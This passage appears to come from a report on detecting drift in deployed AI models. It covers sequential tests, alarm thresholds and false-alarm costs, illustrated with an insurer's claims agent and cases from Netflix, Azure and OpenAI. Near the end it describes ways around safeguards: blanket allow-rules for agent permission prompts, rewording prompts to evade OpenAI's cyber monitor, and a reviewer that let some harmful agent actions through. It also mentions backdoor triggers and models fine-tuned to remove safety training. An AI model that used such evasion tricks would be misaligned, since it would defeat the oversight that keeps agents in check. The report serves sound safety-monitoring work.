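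Dhodapkar and Pishori used these levels to predict violations several steps ahead. They collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks and used 285 of them to estimate how often an agent moves from one risk level to another. On the other 72 runs, their monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps early, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

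These results look less impressive when we account for the type of task. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging did. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, without examining any of their steps, would have caught 97% of all violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The test therefore gives little evidence that tracking risk levels improves accuracy. The labels are also crude, since an email counted as a leak even if the agent had removed the private details first.

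The study's "safety drift" happens within one task, not after a model change. The closest it comes to a model change is 19 extra runs with Claude Haiku, which had similar violation rates. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that these runs are too few to be conclusive. The three dimensions are still a sensible checklist for deciding which actions need the strictest limits.

### When the average improves but some people are worse off

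An update can reduce the total number of errors and still harm one group. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims are in Spanish, and the approved model gets 0.5% of claims wrong in every language. An update cuts the error rate to 0.3% for the other 9,000 claims but raises it to 2% for the Spanish ones. Total errors fall from 50 a day to 47, even though errors on Spanish claims rise from 5 to 20.

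Aldridge and Krawciw constructed a synthetic example in which several standard measures miss this kind of harm. After retraining, a fraud model starts treating membership in one customer group as a sign of fraud. The company adjusts the model's threshold to keep the overall share of declined transactions at 12.5%, and losses from fraud barely change. But the share of legitimate transactions that the model declines rises from 11% to 25% in the affected group and falls from 11% to 5% among everyone else.

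The measure that raised an alarm tracked whether the model's wrong decisions were near misses or confident mistakes. The overall decline rate, fraud losses and total cost of errors did not raise one. Total cost missed the problem partly because the calculation set the cost of wrongly declining a customer at a tenth of the cost of missing a fraud. A limit based on total cost depends heavily on such estimates.

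*RADE* recommends that the maximum probability for a severe harm should hold within each affected group, not only on average. For reversible errors, the insurer can't simply apply its 1.5% limit to each language, because that figure came from the capacity of the whole team, which could easily reverse 20 Spanish payments a day. A group limit has to be based on how high a chance of a wrong payment is acceptable for one policyholder. The insurer should also choose the groups carefully, because small groups produce too few errors a day for a stable rate, and every additional limit adds another chance of a false alarm.

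### Warning levels below the limit

After the third update in the table, the rate of wrong payments is 1.4%, which is within the limit. That is an average of 140 a day, but if errors occur independently, the staff would face more than 150 on almost one day in five.

A warning level gives the insurer time to act before that happens. A level of 1.0%, halfway between the baseline and the limit, would be crossed at the second update. Staff could then investigate two updates before the system reached the limit, while it kept paying claims. A per-update rule is also useful here, because an update that takes wrong payments from 0.2% to 0.9% is within both levels but should still be investigated.

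Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a similar approach for credit-risk models. It compares the largest relative change in any category with a cut-off that the bank chooses, which should be lower where an inaccurate model could lose more money. The bank can also use two cut-offs, investigating the model above the lower one and rebuilding it above the higher one. For the insurer, a rise from 0.5% to its limit of 1.5% is a relative change of 2, so a cut-off of 2 would match the limit only while the baseline stays at 0.5%. From a baseline of 1.4%, the same cut-off would allow a rise to 4.2%.

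### Where published thresholds come from

Companies that don't want to derive a limit can find ready-made ones, and the best known belong to the population stability index (PSI). Banks use it to check whether their current customers still resemble the ones they used to build a credit model. It compares the share of cases in each category now (P) with the share at the baseline (q):

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

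By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues attribute these cut-offs to Lewis and treat them as a rule of thumb. They also note that the fixed cut-offs don't adjust for sample size or the number of categories, though both affect the values that chance alone can produce.

The cut-offs would work poorly for the insurer. With two categories, wrong and correct payments, a rise in wrong payments from 0.5% to 1.5% gives a PSI of about 0.011, far below the level for even a small change, although it would use up all the staff's capacity. The index would not reach 0.1 until about 4.8% of payments were wrong, or 480 a day. A harmless change can score much higher. If an update raised the share of letters that open with the policyholder's first name from 50% to 75%, the PSI would be 0.27, a "substantial"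 change. Banks use the index for the mix of customers, not for rare failures, so this is partly a misuse, though an easy one to make.

Other published thresholds are proposals or choices by researchers, and none of them comes from a measured level of tolerable harm:

| Threshold | What it applies to | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.5 | Population accuracy index, which tracks how much less precise a credit model's predictions have become | Recommendation by its inventors, Taplin and Hunt |
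| 0.1 | An average effect size across categories | Proposal by du Pisanie and colleagues, based on simulated examples |
| 3 or 4 standard deviations | Distance of a drift measure from its normal value | Choice by Aldridge and Krawciw: 3 for fraud, where missed drift could break fair-lending rules, and 4 for trading |
| 85% within five steps | Chance that an agent's run ends in a violation | Choice by Dhodapkar and Pishori |
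| 5 percentage points | Acceptable loss of sensitivity or specificity | Setting in the simulations by Feng and colleagues |

Some drift measures can give strange results. Du Pisanie and colleagues constructed a small example in which the old and new values did not overlap, yet the population accuracy index was 0.86, which officially means no substantial change.

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects insurers to justify the thresholds they choose, and suggests using past model changes as examples. The claims insurer could do this by checking which of its earlier updates would have crossed 1.0% or 1.5%, and whether those were the ones that caused trouble.

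## Deciding how much evidence should trip the override

The insurer has set its unsafe limit at 1.5% wrong payments, but it can only estimate the actual rate from the claims its staff grade. Suppose they grade 400 randomly chosen claims a day. On average, a day's sample will contain two wrong payments under the approved model and six under the altered one, but the count will vary from day to day. The evidence threshold sets how strong the evidence for the higher rate must be before the override trips. With a low threshold, the override will often stop a sound system, but a high threshold will let wrong payments continue for longer.

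### Why a 5% test trips far more than 5% of the time

An ordinary significance test run every evening will trip the override falsely many times a year, because its false-positive rate applies to each day separately. In 400 graded claims, the approved model produces five or more wrong payments on about 5% of days, so a rule that trips at five is roughly a 5% test. Over a year, that rule will trip falsely about 19 times, and the first false trip will probably come within two weeks.

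Pooling all the claims since the update doesn't solve the problem. The estimated error rate moves a little with each new claim, and chance can push it over the threshold. A rule that trips at the first crossing will trip even if the estimate would soon have fallen back. If the checks continue forever, a false trip is practically certain.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) show in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* how much repeated testing can increase false alarms. They simulated 100 comparisons between two streams of data with identical distributions, testing at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised a false alarm in 64 comparisons and the Mann–Whitney test in 57. Both are standard tests whose false alarm rate stays at 5% only if they are run once. A third test, designed for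 repeated checks, raised no false alarms. They worked at Netflix, where they had seen developers repeat ordinary tests on software releases in the hope of catching faults early.

An override needs a rule that stays valid when software checks it after every claim. If the insurer instead tested only once, after a fixed number of claims, an early test could miss moderate drift, and a late one would let severe drift continue until then.

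### Adding up the evidence: the CUSUM test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises with evidence of drift and falls with evidence against it. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* credits it to the statistician E. S. Page, who proposed it in 1954. For each graded claim, the test compares how likely the result would be at the unsafe rate, 1.5%, and at the approved rate, 0.5%. The logarithm of that ratio is the step, s:

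- **Wrong payment:** s = ln(0.015 / 0.005) = +1.099
- **Correct payment:** s = ln(0.985 / 0.995) = −0.0101

The score after claim k is then

gₖ = max(0, gₖ₋₁ + sₖ), with g₀ = 0

and the override trips as soon as gₖ reaches a threshold, h.

A wrong payment raises the score much more than a correct one lowers it, because a wrong payment is three times as likely at the unsafe rate as at the approved model's rate, while a correct payment is almost equally likely at both. It takes 109 correct payments to cancel one wrong one. The approved model makes a wrong payment about once in 200 claims, so the score has usually returned to zero before the next one. The altered model makes one about every 67 claims, so the score climbs by an average of 0.00653 per claim.

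Restarting the score at zero keeps a good record from hiding a later fault. Without the restart, the score would fall by about 0.00456 per claim under the approved model, reaching about −665 after a year. If an update then raised wrong payments to 1.5%, the score would take more than eight months to climb back to zero. Page suggested the restart on intuitive grounds, and *Change Detection Algorithms* lists several later proofs that it is optimal. One of these is in Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), which proposed simple rules that are asymptotically optimal. Roughly, this means that when false trips must be very rare, no other rule can do much better in the worst case.

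### Choosing the CUSUM threshold

A higher threshold makes false trips rarer and detection slower. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* states the usual way to handle this trade-off, which is to set a minimum average time to a false alarm and then look for the rule with the shortest detection delay.

Each time the score returns to zero, a new run begins, which ends when the score either returns to zero again or reaches the threshold h. If the model is still the approved one, the chance that any one run reaches h is at most e⁻ʰ. A false trip therefore takes at least eʰ runs on average, and each run uses at least one claim. The insurer grades 146,000 claims a year, so a threshold of ln(146,000), or 11.9, guarantees at most about one false trip a year. After the model has changed, the score rises by an average of 0.00653 per claim, so it takes about 1,820 claims, or 4.6 days,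 to reach that threshold.

This guarantee is much stricter than the insurer needs. In 199 of every 200 attempts, the first payment is correct and the attempt ends at once, but in the argument each of these has the same chance of success as any other. A threshold of 11.9 would really result in about one false trip in 300 years. Under a closer approximation, which allows for the length of the attempts and the size of the steps, the threshold for one false trip a year is about 6.1. Using this lower threshold cuts the average delay to about 850 claims, or 2.1 days.

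| Claims graded per day | False trips allowed | Guaranteed threshold | Delay | Closer threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | One a year | 11.9 | 4.6 days | 6.1 | 2.1 days |
| 400 | One a month | 9.4 | 3.6 days | 3.7 | 1.2 days |
| 10,000 | One a year | 15.1 | 5.6 hours | 9.4 | 3.2 hours |

All of these figures are approximate, and the insurer should check its chosen threshold by simulating a few thousand years of claims. The altered model makes 100 additional wrong payments a day, so about 460 of them would go through before the override trips under the guaranteed threshold, and about 210 under the closer one.

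Accepting one false trip a month instead of one a year shortens the delay by only about a day, for example from 4.6 days to 3.6 under the guaranteed thresholds. The threshold depends on the logarithm of the time between false trips, so a large change in that time moves it only a little. Grading 10,000 claims a day helps much more, because evidence then arrives 25 times as fast. That may cost too much if people do the grading, and if a language model does it, the insurer also has to watch for changes in the grader.

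The delays assume that grades arrive immediately. If staff grade each day's sample the next morning, the insurer should add up to a day.

CUSUM also detects the altered model faster than a separate daily test with the same rate of false trips. A rule that trips when a day's sample contains eight or more wrong payments would trip falsely about once in 2.6 years and take an average of 3.9 days to detect the altered model. A CUSUM test with the same rate of false trips would take about 2.5 days. The daily rule uses only one day's sample at a time, so a week with seven wrong payments every day would not trip it.

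### When the error rate is neither 0.5% nor 1.5%

The steps in the worked example assume that the rate of wrong payments is either 0.5% or 1.5%. Real updates can land anywhere. With a threshold of 6.1, the average times to a trip are roughly these:

| Actual rate of wrong payments | Wrong payments per day | Average time to a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 1 year |
| 0.8% | 80 | 18 days |
| 1.0% | 100 | 6.6 days |
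| 1.5% | 150 | 2.1 days |
| 3.0% | 300 | 0.7 days |

The test responds quickly to severe drift, as it should, but it also trips within three weeks at 0.8%. That trip is false, because 0.8% isn't unsafe and the staff can easily handle it. The formula uses the unsafe limit, 1.5%, only as the alternative to 0.5%. The test therefore only compares how well those two rates fit the record, and over enough claims, a record with a 0.8% rate can fit 1.5% better.

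To avoid such trips, the insurer can replace the approved rate in the formula with the highest rate it is willing to leave alone. If it chooses 1.0%, its warning level, the steps become ln(0.015/0.010) = +0.405 for a wrong payment and ln(0.985/0.990) = −0.0051 for a correct one. The two rates are harder to tell apart, so if the insurer still allows one false trip a year at 1.0%, detecting 1.5% takes about nine days with 400 graded claims a day, or about 16 hours if it grades all 10,000. It could also run both versions and use the more sensitive one to start an investigation while payments continue.

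Uncertainty about the baseline causes a similar problem. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) summarises the main theoretical results for cases where the distributions before and after the change are known, but the insurer has only an estimate of its baseline. If it graded 10,000 claims under the approved model and found 50 wrong payments (0.5%), the true rate could easily be 0.6%. At that rate, the test would trip falsely about every 100 days instead of once a year.

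Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reverses the design problem by fixing the acceptable delay and then making false alarms as rare as possible. This could suit the insurer better, because it knows more about the cost of delay than about the exact baseline. If it can tolerate 200 additional wrong payments and the altered model makes 100 a day, it has to detect the change within two days. It can then work out how many false trips that limit implies, and grade more claims if the number is too high.

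### Testing by betting

Another way to allow constant checking is to measure the evidence by a bettor's winnings. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets, claim by claim, that the error rate has risen. The odds are set so that no bettor can expect to gain if the rate is still acceptable. If the winnings grow large, the rate probably isn't acceptable.

For the insurer, the bettor's wealth could be multiplied by 3 after a wrong payment and by 0.98995 after a correct one. These are the same likelihood ratios as in the CUSUM test, without the logarithms. At the approved rate, the average multiplier is

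0.005 × 3 + 0.995 × 0.98995 = 1

so the bettor breaks even on average. At 1.5%, wealth tends to grow.

The override trips when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false trip, so α = 5% gives a threshold of 20. Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that if the rate is still acceptable, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. If the bettor stopped at 20 and had more than a 5% chance of getting there, the average final wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. That is more than the starting wealth, which is impossible in a game with no expected gain.

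The 5% limit on the chance of a false trip holds however long the bet runs. CUSUM gives a weaker assurance, because it will eventually trip falsely and the threshold only controls how often. It is the same bet, except that it tops the bettor's wealth back up to 1 whenever it falls below 1. These top-ups make a false trip inevitable, but they also keep earlier losses from delaying the detection of a late change.

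Betting suits announced updates, because the insurer can start a new bet at each one. If an update raises wrong payments to 1.5%, the bet will detect it after about 520 graded claims, or 1.3 days. With one update a month, the insurer could expect at most 0.6 false trips a year. But if the provider changes the model silently after a quiet month, the bettor will already have lost almost everything and will need about three weeks to recover and reach 20. CUSUM is the better choice for silent changes because it needs no starting date.

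### A betting test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, adapted this method to changes in a model's behaviour. Their test doesn't need to know in advance what the changed behaviour will look like, because a small neural network learns how to bet:

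1. Give the same prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
2. Score both answers from 0 to 1 with a separate program, for example for toxicity. Call the scores b and b′.
3. Feed each score to the network, φ, which has learned from earlier prompts to give higher values to scores typical of the baseline.
4. Multiply the bettor's wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.
5. Trip if wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise, train the network on the new scores too and continue with the next prompt.

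The network places each bet before training on the result, so it can't win by memorising the data. Its outputs lie between −½ and ½, which keeps the multiplier positive.

The tolerance, ε, works like a fee on every bet. If the two models behave almost identically, the network's winnings don't cover the fee, and wealth shrinks on average. The bet is profitable only if the difference between the models is larger than ε. Richter and colleagues measure this difference as the largest gap between the average values of φ(b) and φ(b′) that any network of the chosen type could produce.

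The researchers first set ε to zero, so that any change counted. They took three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral), fine-tuned each to remove its safety training, and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. Using toxicity scores and an α of 5%, the test detected, within 2,000 prompts, even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, fewer than 5% of runs gave a false positive.

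In the same setting, repeating the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch gave false positives in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models and in none for the third. The betting test's rates were 4.2%, 0% and 0%. Each model had only 24 runs, so 8.3% is two runs and 4.2% is one. This comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the Netflix simulation.

To choose a tolerance above zero, the researchers measured how far behaviour moved after changes that they considered harmless or already understood:

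| ε | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Toxicity of Llama 3 under two sets of sampling settings, which control the randomness and length of its answers |
| 0.0072 | Translation quality of Llama 3 with and without worked examples in the prompt |
| 0.076 | Toxicity of Llama 3 and of a version tuned to refuse less |

At the lowest tolerance (ε), the test consistently detected all five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on unrelated tasks such as mathematics and translation. The detection rate fell as ε rose towards a version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, two settings of ε that should have allowed the change still gave 3 positives in 24 runs. If the true rate were 5%, about 12% of such experiments would give at least three positives, so this isn't strong evidence against the guarantee. The distances were also only estimates, and some were still rising when the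 data ran out.

A tripped override doesn't always mean harm. In the translation test, the researchers compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model that translates much better, and detected the difference in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. An override with this rule would have stopped a system because it had improved. To avoid this, the insurer would need to bet specifically on a rise in wrong payments, as in its own version above.

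A tolerance based on harmless changes can also be too wide. In the one experiment with a larger model, adding examples to the prompt of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 changed its translations so much that ε was 0.0604. The test then found no difference between Llama 3 without examples and a 35-billion-parameter Aya, although Aya's average score was about 55% higher. The insurer can avoid both problems by setting its tolerance in wrong payments, which it has already connected to a level of harm, whereas nobody can say how many wrong payments correspond to an ε of 0.0038.

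The test needs both versions of the model, or saved answers from the old one, and a reliable way to score the behaviour. Random scoring errors slow it down, although in the experiments it eventually reached the same detection rates. Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when it receives a secret phrase. If an update makes the payment agent send money to a stranger whenever a claim contains one unusual word, a test on ordinary claims may never include that word.

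### Sequential tests at Netflix

Netflix has used sequential tests on live software releases, which are closer to the insurer's situation than a laboratory experiment is. In what engineers call a canary test, a small, randomly chosen group of users receives the new version while another group keeps the old one. Lindon and colleagues describe two releases in which their test, set to a 1% chance of a false alarm, detected a fault. In one, it took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. In the other, it took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing. The company's earlier method, based on fixed sample sizes, would have taken at least 30 minutes.

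Their test compares the whole distribution of waiting times in the two groups, not just the average, because a new version could make a few users wait much longer without changing the average. Similarly, an update at the insurer could produce some very large overpayments without changing the average payment.

The test can also end with a favourable result. The developer chooses a difference too small to matter, and the test stops once the evidence gives high confidence that the real difference is smaller. A betting test designed only to detect harm would keep running indefinitely on a good update. The insurer could use the favourable result to decide when a new version may handle more claims.

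*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) proposes a related test that needs only the number of events in each group. The test turns the counts into odds that the groups differ and stops when the odds reach 1/α. In one release, it took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60% of devices. The test allows traffic to vary over time, as long as it varies by the same proportion in both groups.

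This would help the insurer with storms. Suppose it sends half of its claims, at random, to each version and grades 200 from each per day. If the versions are equally good, each wrong payment is equally likely to come from either, even when a storm raises the error rate of both. If the new version makes three times as many errors as the old one, 75% of the wrong payments will come from it. A bettor can therefore multiply their wealth by 1.5 when a wrong payment comes from the new version and by 0.5 when it comes from the old one. The bettor's wealth reaches 20 after about 24 wrong payments on average. With error rates of 0.5% and 1.5%, the two samples together contain about four wrong payments a day, so the test takes about six days.

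The insurer needs six days, compared with Netflix's 11 seconds, because its data arrives much more slowly. Netflix's software logs every successful start automatically, which provides a large sample within a few seconds. The insurer gets a handful of graded errors a day. A better test can use those errors more efficiently, but the insurer can get them faster only by grading more.

### When one event is enough

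The insurer has already decided to stop at the first confirmed leak of a medical report, so a leak should trip the override without any statistics. The betting method supports the same rule. If the approved model would leak a report once in a million claims and a faulty update once in a thousand, one leak would multiply the bettor's wealth by 1,000, far above the threshold of 20. A wrong payment multiplies it by only 3. But both leak rates are guesses, so the rule shouldn't depend on them.

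A separate rule for events such as leaks also covers some isolated changes that a statistical test would miss. Although the rule can't prevent the first leak, it can prevent the second, even if the payment agent's ordinary error rate stays at 0.5% throughout.

The event has to be certain, however. If software scans outgoing messages for medical details and wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, then at one message per claim it will raise ten false alarms a day. Tripping the override at the first flag would make the system unusable. The insurer can safely trip it at once on facts that its own records establish, such as a medical report going to an address that appears nowhere in the claim file. When a flag is less certain, the insurer can hold that message until a staff member has checked it, and trip the override if they confirm the leak.

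## Weighing and reducing false alarms

To decide how many false trips to accept, the insurer has to compare what they cost with what a missed trip costs.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose stopping the claims system costs the insurer $20,000, mostly in wages for staff who process claims by hand while engineers examine the update. If the drift is real and nobody stops the system, it makes 100 extra wrong payments a day, which cost $200 each on average. Complaints reveal the problem after five days, by which time the insurer has lost 100 × $200 × 5 = $100,000.

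Let C be the cost of stopping, L the loss if real drift runs on, and p the probability that the drift is unsafe. Stopping costs C whether or not the drift is real. Carrying on costs nothing if the drift is harmless and L if it isn't, which averages out at pL. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

p > C / L

For the insurer, C/L is 20%, so it should stop even when the drift is probably harmless. If it faced ten alarms that each had a 30% chance of being real, stopping every time would cost $200,000, and about seven of the stops would be unnecessary. Carrying on every time would cost about $300,000.

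L includes only the loss that a stop can still prevent. If complaints would reveal the problem within two days anyway, L would be $40,000 and the insurer should stop only if the probability of a real problem is above 50%. The rule also requires a dollar value for the harm, so it can't replace the separate limit for leaked medical reports.

A statistical test alone can't give p, which also depends on how common unsafe updates are. If 1 update in 20 is unsafe, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 19. In the betting test, the bettor's wealth is how many times more likely the record is at an error rate of 1.5% than at 0.5%, so multiplying the odds by the wealth gives the new odds. When the wealth reaches 20, the odds are 20 to 19 and p is 51%, which easily justifies a stop.

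### Why half of the trips can be false

An accurate check can still be wrong half the time that it trips, if unsafe updates are rare. Suppose the insurer checks each update once, and the check trips on 95% of unsafe updates and 5% of safe ones. Out of 400 updates:

- 20 are unsafe, and the check trips on 19 of them.
- 380 are safe, and the check trips on 19 of them too.

Half of the 38 trips are false, so the check's precision (the share of its trips that are correct) is 50%. Its recall (the share of unsafe updates that it catches) is 95%.

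Stopping at every trip still saves money, because 50% of trips catch an unsafe update, well above the 20% needed to break even. The 38 stops cost $760,000 and the one missed update costs $100,000, for a total of $860,000. Without an override, the 20 unsafe updates would cost $2 million.

If unsafe updates were much rarer, at 1 in 100, only 16% of the trips would be correct, and the insurer would lose money by stopping at each one. It would break even at 1 in 77. An insurer with a dozen updates a year has little data on how often they are unsafe, so it should try several rates before settling on a rule.

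### Requiring several checks to agree

The insurer could run more than one check and stop only if enough of them trip. If each check has the same accuracy as before and they make their mistakes independently, 400 updates would turn out like this:

| Rule for stopping | Stops | Correct stops | Unsafe updates missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check trips | 38 | 50% | 5% | $860,000 |
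| Either of two checks trips | 57 | 35% | 0.3% | $1,145,000 |
| Both of two checks trip | 19 | 95% | 9.8% | $575,000 |
| At least two of three checks trip | 23 | 88% | 0.7% | $467,000 |

Both checks trip on a safe update only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, which is why requiring both removes almost all the false stops. But both trip on an unsafe update only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the rule misses almost twice as many unsafe updates as a single check. That is a good trade at these prices. If a missed update cost more than $400,000, the insurer would do better with one check. Two out of three works well in both respects, because one mistaken check can neither cause a stop nor prevent one. (The costs leave out the expense of running the additional checks.)

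It is a large assumption that the checks trip independently. If the three checks count wrong payments, upheld complaints and payments that staff reverse, a hailstorm could raise all three counts even if no model had changed. If such shared causes trip all three checks at once on 2% of safe updates, and each check trips on 5% of safe updates overall, only about 70% of stops would be correct under either voting rule.

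Shared blind spots cause a similar problem. If all three checks rely on the same grading model, they will all miss any kind of error that the grader accepts. Suppose this happens with 3% of unsafe updates, and each check still misses 5% overall. A rule that requires two of the three checks to flag an update would then miss 3.1% of unsafe updates, compared with 0.7% if the checks failed independently. Adding more checks with the same grader would barely help.

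The insurer should therefore choose checks that give false alarms for different reasons. Storms have little effect on a comparison of the old and new versions on the same claims, and a change in the grading model has no effect on a sample that staff grade. The insurer can also count how often two checks trip together in weeks without a model change. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% weekly false-trip rate, this should happen about once in 400 weeks, so two coincidences in one year would be a clear warning that the checks are not independent.

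### How Microsoft stops faulty releases

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic override for software releases at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure had more than 300 releases a day, and its machines constantly suffered hardware faults and network timeouts, so a fault that followed a release was often unrelated to it. In one case, machines kept failing before and after an operating system update because their firmware was defective.

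Gandalf decides whether to stop a release in four steps:

1. It forecasts the normal number of each type of fault from the past 30 days, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast.
2. Each fault counts as a vote against every release that reached the same machine before it, and as a veto in favour of every release that arrived after it. Votes count for more when the fault came soon after the release.
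3. It ignores a suspected release unless at least 80% of the machines with the fault received that release in the same period.
4. A classifier trained on past cases decides whether the damage is large enough to justify a stop, based on measures such as the number of machines and customers affected.

The vetoes deal with faults that began before the change. Similarly, if wrong payments at the insurer were already rising before an update, that would be evidence against blaming the update. When Li and colleagues removed the vetoes, precision fell by 8.7% and recall stayed the same.

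The reported 2018 results cover two kinds of software. For the software on the machines that run customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. The recall figure means only that no faulty release caused a major outage, so smaller faults may have got through.

Gandalf assessed more than 1,200 releases for the services that manage the infrastructure. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Its precision was therefore 94.9%, as reported. Its recall in the usual sense was also 94.9%, because it caught 37 of 39 real faults. The reported recall of 99.8% makes sense only as the share of all releases in which Gandalf did not miss a fault.

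About 3% of these releases were faulty, so the insurer's 5% false-trip rate would have produced about 58 false alarms. Gandalf produced two, a rate of about 0.2%, and its high precision depended on that low rate. The insurer is unlikely to match it, because Azure's software, like Netflix's, logs its own faults.

Azure teams with few engineers preferred an alarm that was almost always right, while those running critical services would not accept any missed faults. When Azure rushed out a fix for Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws, it tuned Gandalf for very high recall because it had enough engineers to investigate every alarm. This fits the cost rule, since false alarms are easier to handle with spare engineers and a missed fault does more harm when it affects millions of machines. Most of Gandalf's false alarms came in the early test environments, where stopping a rollout disrupts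 few customers.

### Rerouting suspected cyberattacks at OpenAI

OpenAI runs an automatic override on a deployed language model, but suspected misuse by a user triggers it, not drift. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and could not rule out that it would seriously aid cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model checks whether they are harmful or high-risk. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system sends high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks.

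OpenAI tested the reasoning model on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled:

| What the monitor judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four of the responses the monitor flagged did not belong in the high-risk or harmful categories. The company had chosen hard examples, including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic. Precision on ordinary traffic could be higher because most cases are easier, or lower because real attacks are rarer.

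The company says it chose to catch as many dangerous requests as possible, accepting lower precision. It also acknowledges that false positives lengthen the review queue, which can delay finding real attackers. A sensitive alarm can therefore slow detection if reviewers can't investigate everything it flags.

Some users soon ran into the rerouting. In the Hacker News post *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber reported noticing on February 12 that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, and later reported that the problem had returned even after identity verification, which was supposed to restore access. In a separate thread started by usefulposter, connorshinn wrote that a bug at OpenAI had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse and that the company seemed to have fixed it. Neither user's account gives the number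 of people affected.

OpenAI had warned in *Cyber Safety* that it might flag legitimate work. At first, only a test version of the command-line program told users when they were rerouted, and other versions were due to add the notice within days. Users without the notice could easily have mistaken the rerouting for a decline in GPT-5.3-Codex itself. If the insurer's override reroutes claims, it should therefore record which model handled each one, or its drift measurements will mix the two models.

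*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blog article, reports another burst of false alarms in July 2026, this time from a separate safeguard also known as Auto-review, in which a second agent approves or denies the coding agent's proposed actions. Version 0.144.0 of the program reportedly gave this reviewer new instructions on July 9, and it began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. Version 0.144.2 restored the old instructions four days later.

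*Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), from the independent release tracker Tech Dev Notes, confirms the date of the first version. The article also quotes an OpenAI release note about "rolling back a prompting regression". The article is the only source for the blocked uploads and gives no false-alarm rate, so they count as unconfirmed. If the account is correct, a change to the alarm caused the false alarms, and a change in the insurer's grading model could do the same.

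### What people do when alarms are often false

The $20,000 cost of a stop leaves out one effect of a false alarm, which is that people may take the next alarm less seriously. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, saw something similar at OpenAI, where the coding agent kept stopping to ask users for permission. Users responded in several ways:

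- Some switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions.
- A sizable minority of the company's own users wrote a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.
- Some approved requests without fully understanding them, because they were tired or lacked the expertise.

Almost all of these permission requests were for acceptable actions, which makes them similar to false alarms. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a user's approval. The automatic reviewer denied only seven of them. If its judgements were right, a user who approved every request without reading it would have been correct 99% of the time.

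OpenAI introduced Auto-review to reduce these interruptions. In four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three of the 10,000 actions led to a question for the user. But in a test with artificial examples of an agent overstepping its instructions, the reviewer denied 90.3% of the harmful actions and would have allowed the rest.

At Azure, a manager bypassed an alarm that turned out to be correct. Gandalf stopped an update to one service because another service had begun to fail. The team behind the update said from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the manager asked to continue the release. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found a fault in its update. The team had a fix in place by the time customers reported problems, but investigating the first alarm promptly might have spared those customers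 the fault.

Bypasses like this can be expensive for the insurer. Suppose managers bypass a quarter of the trips from the single check and are no better than chance at picking the false ones. They avoid about 10 stops but let about five more unsafe updates keep running. The total cost over 400 updates rises from $860,000 to about $1.15 million. A check with fewer false trips would save money on stops and give managers less reason to bypass it.

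Trust in alarms can also grow. Li and colleagues report that experienced engineers at Azure were sceptical of Gandalf until it caught faults that experts had missed. Many teams then refused to continue a release without its approval. The researchers think it helped that every alarm came with evidence, such as the faults involved, where they occurred, and how the numbers had changed since the release. The insurer could attach to each trip the wrong payments that caused it, along with the old version's results on the same claims.

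People may also learn to avoid setting off an alarm. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* advises developers to replace words that it says trigger OpenAI's cyber monitor, for example by writing "credential-leak" instead of "token exfiltration". If many legitimate users did this, the monitor would produce fewer false alarms, but attackers could use the same trick.

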